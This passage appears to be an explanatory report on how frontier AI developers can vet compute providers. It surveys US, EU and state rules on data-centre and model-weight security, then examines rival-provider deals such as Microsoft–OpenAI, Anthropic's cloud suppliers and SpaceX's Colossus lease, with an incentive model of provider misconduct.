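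NDTV Profit, citing unnamed people, reports that the wider agreement between the two countries includes terms to keep sensitive technology from hostile states. The 2024 scheme gave examples of what such terms might require, including a ban on anyone who works for a blacklisted organisation, but nobody has published the terms that apply to G42.

**Security.** The Commerce Department required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without saying what they were. The chips will operate under G42's own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Khaleej Times describes as approved under US guidelines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the conditions on his company's separate approval "very strict". Both accounts come from companies that wanted the approvals.

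G42 has to report to the US government, but the frequency and contents of its reports are not public. The best available guide to what officials might want is the 2024 rule, which calls for reports twice a year on inventory, users and uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its export rules for the UAE in July 2026. Under the new rule, the Emirati government and approved companies can import advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the bureau's summary in the Federal Register (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, which would run until early April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a decision based on US interests and their record of compliance. The rule also approves eight American companies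 by name, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Anthropic or any neocloud.

The published criteria for approval cover compliance and US interests, not physical safety, so a developer has to judge for itself how safe a site is from attack. BIS relaxed the rules only four months after the drone strikes on Amazon's facilities in the UAE.

### Europe's duty to protect the model and its building

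The EU instead regulates the developer, wherever it trains. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. In the Act, "provider" means the developer, so a compute provider that only rents out machines has no duty under Article 55.

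Under this duty, a developer that sells its model in Europe remains responsible for the infrastructure even if it rents the data centre, so it needs a contract that gives it evidence and some control. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model for evaluation, but the AI Act does not give it an express power to enter a landlord's data centre for this purpose.

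"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signatories commit to naming the attackers their defences should stop, which must include at least outside criminals and insiders. For unreleased weights, the measures include a register of every device and location that stores a copy, strong encryption, protected hardware while the weights are in use, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices. A company may use other measures that achieve the same ends. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

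The register and the inspections are the most useful parts for vetting, because a developer cannot keep a register or carry out inspections at a rented site without the provider's help. The code does not require protection against the strongest states, so a signatory could comply with defences well below RAND's SL5.

Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, does apply to compute providers. Cloud and data-centre companies must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. National authorities can inspect the most important companies on site. These duties cover the security of services in general, so an inspector may find a provider compliant without examining how it protects model weights.

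A common EU certificate for cloud services would help, but governments have argued about it for years. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft in 2020. France and some other countries wanted the highest level to exclude providers subject to foreign law, which would have kept out the American hyperscalers. Other countries objected. The Commission had still not adopted the scheme in January 2026, when it proposed revising the law behind the scheme.

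France runs its own scheme, SecNumCloud, whose hardest requirement is independence from non-European law. The French cybersecurity agency publishes a list of approved services, and in December 2025 it approved S3NS, a Thales subsidiary that runs Google's cloud technology. This is an official judgement about a named provider, but the standard is for cloud services in general.

### California and New York regulate the developer

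California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. This duty covers weights on rented machines, but the law places no duty on the compute provider. A developer that misstates how it follows its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to check what its provider does. The developer may remove details from the published version to protect its security or trade secrets.

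SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a leak from a rented cluster under this requirement until someone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and similarly regulates large developers, which will have 72 hours to report an incident. Google and SpaceX both train models and rent out compute. These laws give them duties for their own models, but not for models that customers train on the compute they rent out.

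California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### What officials have published about providers

| Scheme | Published so far | Published finding on a provider's security? |
| --- | --- | --- |
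| US data-centre scheme, 2024 to 2026 | Criteria; no approved data centre appears to have reached the public list | No |
| Diffusion Rule | Conditions that never applied | No |
| US rule of November 2026 | Rules and a call for comments | No |
| UAE approvals | Names of approved companies | Approval only, without reasons |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties, commitments and a list of signatories | None known |
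| SB 53 | Frameworks that developers wrote about themselves | No |
| FedRAMP and SecNumCloud | Lists of approved services | Approval against a general standard |

A developer can use the lists to rule out some suppliers. It will learn little about the rest, because none of these schemes has published an inspector's account of how well a named data centre protects a frontier model. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. Officials could still publish the date and scope of an inspection, the standard they applied and whether the operator fixed the problems they found.

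### Proposals to make providers report and officials inspect

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) want the US government to treat compute somewhat as it treats bank accounts. Providers would verify the identity of their large customers, keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched official high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would try to persuade other countries to adopt it. Egan and Heim prefer this to banning Chinese customers outright because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but a chip can't be recalled once it has left the country.

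The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations. Providers could estimate a customer's total from the chip-hours on their bills, but the result would depend on the utilisation they assumed. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 90 days uses 43.2 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, the customer could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, it would have performed about 6 × 10^25. With a threshold of 10^26, a report would be required under the first estimate but not the second, so the law would have to specify which one providers should use.

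A customer could also stay under the threshold by splitting a run among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate, and ask the government to clarify how much information competition law lets them share. The November 2026 export rule adopts part of their idea, but it measures how much capacity a customer can access rather than how many operations the customer has performed, and it covers only restricted countries.

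Such a scheme vets the customer, but it would also help officials vet the provider, because they would know which data centres were hosting frontier runs and could inspect those first. Heim and colleagues develop this idea into four roles for the provider: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. Companies that supply compute to their own AI laboratories would have the same duties, so that nobody could avoid these duties by calling the compute internal.

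Only the first role concerns whether the provider itself is safe. The others depend on the provider's honesty and are limited by what it can check. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot currently confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

Officials could also make their own checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a series of steps. Developers would first have to notify the government before a frontier run, later submit a risk assessment that covered their security, and eventually might need the regulator's approval for the run. Owners of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports of how much they used their chips.

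An auditor could check these reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the model. Some chips in a large cluster would miss the deadline because they were broken, so auditors would need to allow for a normal failure rate. Inspectors might later visit to count the chips and look for tampering.

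Amodei's proposal of November 2026 goes further in testing the defences because it includes simulated attacks on the protection of model weights. It would also let the government block training it considered too dangerous. The nearest official precedent is the withdrawn Diffusion Rule, which included staged break-ins. Attack tests are stronger evidence of security than customer registers or usage reports, which don't show whether a thief could copy the model.

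### Objections and replies

Industry objected to the Diffusion Rule as soon as it appeared. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman, head of a technology trade group, complained that the administration had rushed a complex rule without proper consultation and that the rule could fragment supply chains. Supporters of regulation usually reply that the burden falls on very few companies. Belfield points out that a frontier developer starts a large training run only once or twice a year and already does much of the planning a regulator would ask for.

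That reply answers the objection about paperwork well but the one about delay less well, because a regulator that kept a large finished cluster idle would cost the developer millions of dollars a day. Inspections during construction would avoid most of the delay, as private approval in stages does, provided officials had enough skilled staff to keep up.

Protecting customers' secrets is harder. Egan and Heim argue that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, so counting it requires no new intrusion. But sharing a customer list can reveal a developer's plans, and under the November 2026 rule some of this information goes to the companies that supply the chips. A duty to verify workloads would also give a provider that builds its own models a legal reason to study a rival's. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring providers to report directly to them and to keep the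 reports from their own AI teams, though someone would need to check that providers obeyed.

Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones cannot afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. A high compute threshold partly answers this criticism, because only the largest developers, including Anthropic, would cross it, but it does not help small compute providers. A hyperscaler that already meets FedRAMP's high standard can spread the cost over thousands of government and commercial customers, while a neocloud with one frontier tenant cannot. The UAE rule gives a more direct advantage to the eight companies it names, which can skip an application that their competitors have to make. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would make it easier for newcomers to qualify.

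Strict rules could also move training to another country. Heim and colleagues accept that, for this reason, several governments would need to adopt their scheme. Belfield would refuse advanced chips to countries without certified oversight, and the Diffusion Rule would have made American companies with worldwide approval keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Both measures work only while other countries depend on American chip technology and the US government is willing to restrict access to it. NVIDIA argued in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would do nothing for security and would weaken America's position. The government has since made it easier to build in the UAE.

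The EU avoids some of this problem by applying its duty to developers that sell models there. A developer that moves its training from Texas to Abu Dhabi still has to protect the weights and the data centre if it wants European customers. But European officials would have to rely largely on the developer's documents, because they have no right to inspect data centres in either place.

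## Case reports: renting compute from a competitor

Contracts, stock-market filings and company statements reveal more than government reviews do about how a provider behaves once a developer depends on it, especially since SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026 and had to describe their largest deals to investors. The best-documented cases are Microsoft supplying OpenAI; Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplying Anthropic; and SpaceX leasing compute to Anthropic. All of these providers also build models that compete with their customers' models.

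### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 began an exclusive partnership, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This suited OpenAI when it was a small laboratory with little revenue, but its need for chips kept growing, and in June 2024 Microsoft agreed to let it use Oracle's machines as an extension of Azure. The main restrictions then ended in stages.

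| Date | What OpenAI could do |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Rent only from Microsoft |
| January 2025 | Rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it |
| October 2025 | Rent new capacity from anyone, after promising to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |
| April 2026 | Also sell all its products through any cloud |

OpenAI soon turned to another rival, Google. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent compute from Google, and in July OpenAI added Google to its public list of companies that process its customers' data. The list is good evidence that Google's machines help serve ChatGPT, which competes with Google's Gemini, but it does not show that OpenAI trains models on them. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had deals with both Google and Amazon before the April 2026 change.

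The April change followed a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI made a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, and in March Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over it, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. Microsoft feared that selling OpenAI's products through Amazon would breach the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI got its way, but only after years of growth had given it bargaining power. A small developer that accepts exclusivity should ask for it to end on a set date.

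Under the current terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's new products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to the weights and architecture of OpenAI's released models, so Microsoft has little reason to steal them. Its rights to confidential research methods, and to models meant only for internal use, would expire sooner. OpenAI's main concerns about Microsoft are therefore protecting those research secrets and whether Microsoft keeps supplying enough chips.

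OpenAI and Microsoft still depend on each other. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of delivering its services in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. Even so, it has begun to build its own frontier models to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

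### Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic avoided an exclusive supplier, but its three large cloud providers also sell on its behalf, compete with it and own shares in it. The spending figures below come from its October 2026 prospectus (S-1), as reported by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and by Hindustan Times. The figures for Amazon's investments come from InterCapital, and those for Microsoft's come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

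| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute Anthropic has agreed to buy | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | $111 billion | $31 billion |
| Stake in Anthropic | $13 billion invested by April 2026, up to $20 billion more on milestones; no votes | Large early investor; no votes | Up to $5 billion promised in November 2025 |
| Sells Claude to its own customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
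| Competing models | Nova | Gemini | MAI |

Anthropic also relies on its compute providers for sales. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A provider in a dispute with Anthropic could therefore put pressure on its income as well as its compute.

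Anthropic tells investors that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". It adds that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this warning is not evidence that any provider has held back chips. It is still useful because Anthropic knows the contracts and had good commercial reason to avoid annoying its suppliers.

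The contracts with the three clouds mostly allow cancellation only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). This makes it hard for a cloud to drop Anthropic in favour of its own models. Anthropic would also find it hard to leave, because it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If it merely suspected that a provider was reading its data, it could move the work elsewhere but would still owe the money.

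Renting from several companies reduces this dependence. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that using several providers gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller developers have, but notes that some of the contracted capacity does not yet have power or permits. Spare capacity also helps only if the software runs on it, and much of what Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google is those companies' own chips, Trainium and TPUs. A job written for one needs work before it can run on the other or on NVIDIA's GPUs.

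Anthropic is also trying to separate the machines it uses from the cloud company. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, it leases chips itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct and places them in dedicated buildings that others operate for it. This arrangement keeps the rival cloud company out of the management plane.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, attacked Anthropic for months before SpaceX rented compute to it. In September 2025 he wrote that Anthropic had never had a chance of winning, and in January 2026 he joked that its name destined it to become misanthropic, as 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026) recounts. On 12 February, after Anthropic raised $30 billion, he accused its model of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil".

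On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre whose mix of chips had made it awkward for SpaceX's own training. Anthropic was desperate for capacity. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Analysts told Roytburg (*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, 2026) that SpaceX was about to sell shares and wanted a famous customer. Musk said SpaceX agreed because he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed. In July he wrote that he had been wrong about the company.

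By June, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with the ones Anthropic filed in October. Under the October terms, the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December. The maximum total is $120.5 billion.

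The increase does not necessarily mean a higher price per GPU, because the reported terms do not include a new chip count. The full rate in the June terms is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, including storage and networking. At that rate, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. If SpaceX delivers fewer GPUs of a similar type, Anthropic has agreed to pay more for each.

**The exit.** SpaceX, Musk and Anthropic have described the right to cancel in different ways.

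| Date in 2026 | Source | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public prospectus | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | A 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice "thereafter" |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | Three months fixed, then 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Fixed until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, then 90 days' notice |

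IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the second and third accounts by adding three months to 90 days, for a total of roughly 180 days. Musk's version, read literally, would have lasted at least 270 days. A customer should rely on the filed terms rather than a post on X.

Under the October terms, the first agreement could end between 1 April and 1 May 2027, and the second between 30 May and 29 June, depending on which day of the month each fixed period ends. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested the deal would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was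 willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. As of mid-November, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice from either side.

Ninety days' notice is very short for a cluster of this size. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion that Infobae reports Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026. Few suppliers could replace that much capacity in three months. A developer in this position should build alternatives before the fixed period ends, or pay for a longer notice period.

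On the day the deal with Anthropic became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the remark in full in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. The press release did not include this condition, and nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract, as both Roytburg and Euronews (2026) note. Musk did not say how serious the harm would have to be or who would judge it. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

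If the right exists, it matters most during the fixed periods, when SpaceX otherwise has no general right to end the agreements. After that, SpaceX can end both without giving a reason, and the condition would only let it act faster. There is a reasonable case for letting a provider stop a dangerous model, and Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to cut off customers who break the rules. But a rival is badly placed to decide alone when to do so. A developer that accepts such a clause should insist on a definition of harm, an independent person to decide whether it has occurred, and time to move its users elsewhere unless the danger is immediate.

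### Training or serving in Memphis

The evidence suggests Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for serving. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled some usage limits for paying subscribers and said the capacity would help them. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic needed the capacity for inference. Neither account rules out small training jobs or reinforcement learning.

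Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 is less clear, since the company has not said publicly which kind of work it does there. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that the company would expand onto GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June. The newer site is suitable for training, since SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model on it, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

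Whether a cluster is used for training or serving matters less for theft than for reliability, because a serving cluster also holds the weights. A thief at a serving site could not reach the training code and data, or any model Anthropic has not yet sent there. At Colossus 2, the provider's engineers are building a competing model on the same campus, so Anthropic has particular reason to ask whether the two companies share networks, technicians or administrators.

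### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using its power to demand documents. Its staff reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) that the cloud companies had acquired equity, shares of revenue and certain rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could limit other companies' access to chips and engineers. They also warned that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get.

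The last finding matters most to a vetter. It is stronger evidence than a risk warning in a prospectus because the FTC could read the contracts and internal documents. FTC staff did not find that a provider had misused the information or conclude that anyone had broken the law.

OpenAI has since become free to use other compute providers, but companies increasingly invest in customers that then spend the money with them. In April 2026, Amazon offered to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

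Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether each partnership counted as a merger it could review. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Joel Bamford, the official responsible, warned against reading that decision as a clean bill of health for the partnership. The CMA did not examine in any of these cases whether a developer's secrets were safe with its provider.

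The CMA has since turned to the cloud market itself. In July 2025 its inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for their conduct. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses, and in March 2025 that the new administration was continuing it. Easier switching would help AI developers, but rules written for ordinary cloud customers do little for a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place.

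### What a rival could do with its position

A rival provider could misuse its position by copying the customer's model, learning from the customer's business, favouring its own products, raising the price or cutting off supply. The evidence for these risks varies considerably.

**Reading weights or data.** There is no public case of Microsoft, Amazon, Google or SpaceX copying a customer's model without permission. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a skilled administrator might copy a model without leaving a trace visible to the customer, and a customer that found a trace might prefer to settle quietly.

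A developer can hold the encryption keys to its stored checkpoints. It can protect weights in use with confidential computing and attestation, though both have known weaknesses. It can also post its own staff at the site to escort technicians and watch the racks. The surest protection is to keep unreleased models and training methods off a rival's machines. The public terms of the SpaceX deal cover price, duration and notice, but not who holds the keys or whose staff control access to the servers.

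A compute provider learns much about a customer's usage and prices in the course of providing the service. SpaceX can see how much power Anthropic's machines draw at each hour and so estimate how fast demand for Claude is growing. A cloud provider that sells Claude also knows who many of the customers are and what they pay. The FTC's findings and Anthropic's prospectus both confirm that such information reaches providers, but neither shows that a provider's AI team has used it against a customer.

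A case from online retail suggests that a compute provider could realistically use a customer's data to compete with it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers on its shopping site to develop competing products, despite a company policy against it. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' private data in its competing retail business. An AI developer can ask its compute provider for a similar promise. The provider would name the teams that may see the developer's data, agree not to pass anything to its own model builders, and let the developer audit the access records.

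On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company gives new chips first to its own Copilot products and research, and the rest to Azure customers. This is an ordinary business decision and breaks no promise to a customer with reserved capacity, but a customer without a reservation can expect to come after Microsoft's own teams in a shortage. A promise of "priority access" is of little use if the provider's own teams have a higher priority, so the contract should specify the number and type of chips, the delivery dates and the payment due if they arrive late.

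None of these providers is known to have raised a price to weaken a rival. Amazon raised the price of some reserved blocks of GPU time by about 15% in January 2026, The Register reported, but the increase applied to every buyer. Musk has openly kept the option of charging more when the Anthropic deal comes up for renewal, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Because a fixed price lasts only as long as the contract, the right to cancel at 90 days' notice is also a right to renegotiate the price.

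None of these providers is known to have cut off OpenAI or Anthropic. In the clearest examples of an AI company cutting off a competitor, Anthropic was the supplier. In June 2025 it sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Musk complained in January 2026 that Anthropic had also cut off his AI company's engineers, according to 新智元. These cases are a better guide to a supplier's motives than to the consequences of losing a data centre, because a data centre is much harder to replace than a model.

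A long notice period and capacity at several providers are the main protections against a cut-off. A developer can also rehearse the loss of a provider by moving a real share of its users or a training job to another site and measuring how long that takes.

### Whether the rent keeps a rival honest

The usual answer to these concerns is that no provider would risk losing such a large customer. Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg, which would be about $5 billion. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, because outside customers pay so much for the same capacity.

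The argument can be written as a calculation. If a provider keeps the benefit of cheating whether or not anyone finds out, cheating pays when

G > p(L + D)

where G is the gain, p is the chance that the customer detects and proves it, L is the profit the provider then loses, and D is the damages it has to pay. L should be profit rather than revenue, because an empty data centre uses less electricity and may find another tenant.

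The following figures for a case like SpaceX's are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. They are not evidence that SpaceX has considered cheating.

- **Gain:** $5 billion. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so this is what it would save if stolen knowledge replaced six months of work at that rate.
- **Lost profit:** 70% of the $3.1 billion monthly rent, or about $2.2 billion for each month the cluster stands empty. An analyst's estimate of the original deal in Roytburg's article implies a cash margin of roughly 60 to 80%.
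- **Damages:** $10 billion, unless the contract sets a lower limit.

| Situation | Gain | Lost profit | Damages | Cheating pays if the chance of proof is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cluster stands empty for a year | $5 billion | $26 billion | $10 billion | 14% |
| A new tenant moves in after a month | $5 billion | $2.2 billion | $10 billion | 41% |
| The same, and the contract limits damages to $1 billion | $5 billion | $2.2 billion | $1 billion | Any level, even certainty |
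| Empty for a year, but the rival expects a decisive lead worth $100 billion | $100 billion | $26 billion | $10 billion | Any level, even certainty |

In the first situation, the revenue argument works if the customer has a fair chance of proving a theft. If that chance is only 5%, the expected cost of cheating is $1.8 billion, well below the gain. At 20%, the expected cost rises to $7.2 billion, which is more than the gain. Better logs, decoy files and inspections at short notice are therefore worth paying for even if they never catch anyone.

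SpaceX's own lawyers gave a reason to prefer the second situation to the first. In June 2026 they told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, its capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or to SpaceX's own models. They were arguing that SpaceX did not depend on the contract and so did not have to publish it, which gave them an incentive to make Anthropic sound replaceable, but they were probably right given the 2026 shortage. When chips are scarce, the prospect of losing rent does little to restrain a provider, and a developer has the fewest alternatives.

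The argument fails for a rival that believes the race is nearly over, for the reason given in the last row. Some AI companies expect the first to automate AI research to pull far ahead. According to thezvi, Anthropic presents that kind of progress in its prospectus as central to its business. A provider that shared this belief and thought a customer's secrets would put it ahead would compare the rent with the value of the whole market, and it might act on the expected lead even if it was mistaken.

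The calculation looks different for acts that the customer is certain to notice, such as cutting off supply. A provider that does this loses income at once unless it has a better use for the chips. SpaceX's behaviour so far fits this. It enlarged its contract with Anthropic when it could have let it lapse, even though Musk had publicly accused Anthropic of serious faults. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years, and attributed the remaining 20% mostly to the chance that Musk would change his mind.

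An ownership stake adds a restraint that does not depend on detection. If the provider owns a share s of the customer, and the theft lowers the customer's value by H, the provider loses sH even if nobody ever finds out. Cheating then pays only when

G > p(L + D) + sH

If a provider owned 10% of a customer worth $1 trillion, and stealing from that customer cut its value by 5%, the provider would lose $5 billion, enough to cancel the assumed gain. Amazon and Google are in roughly this position with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) does not list SpaceX among Anthropic's backers. The shareholdings that worry competition authorities may therefore make Amazon, Google and Microsoft safer providers, though they can also give these companies more information.

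All these formulas treat the provider as one person who weighs the consequences for the whole company. But an administrator who copies a model for a bonus, a new job or a foreign government does not lose the rent, and neither does a manager who expects to leave before anyone notices. Even a provider with an excellent reason to behave well therefore needs technical limits on what its employees can do.

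The developer can improve most of the terms in its favour. It can reduce what a rival would gain from theft or misuse by sending it only models that are already released. It can make a breach easier to prove by keeping access records where the provider can't alter them. The contract can exclude theft of weights and misuse of the developer's data from any limit on damages, and give the developer the right to leave without paying the remaining commitment if an agreed independent investigator finds a breach. That right matters most in contracts like those with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under which Anthropic would otherwise have to keep paying a provider it no longer trusts.
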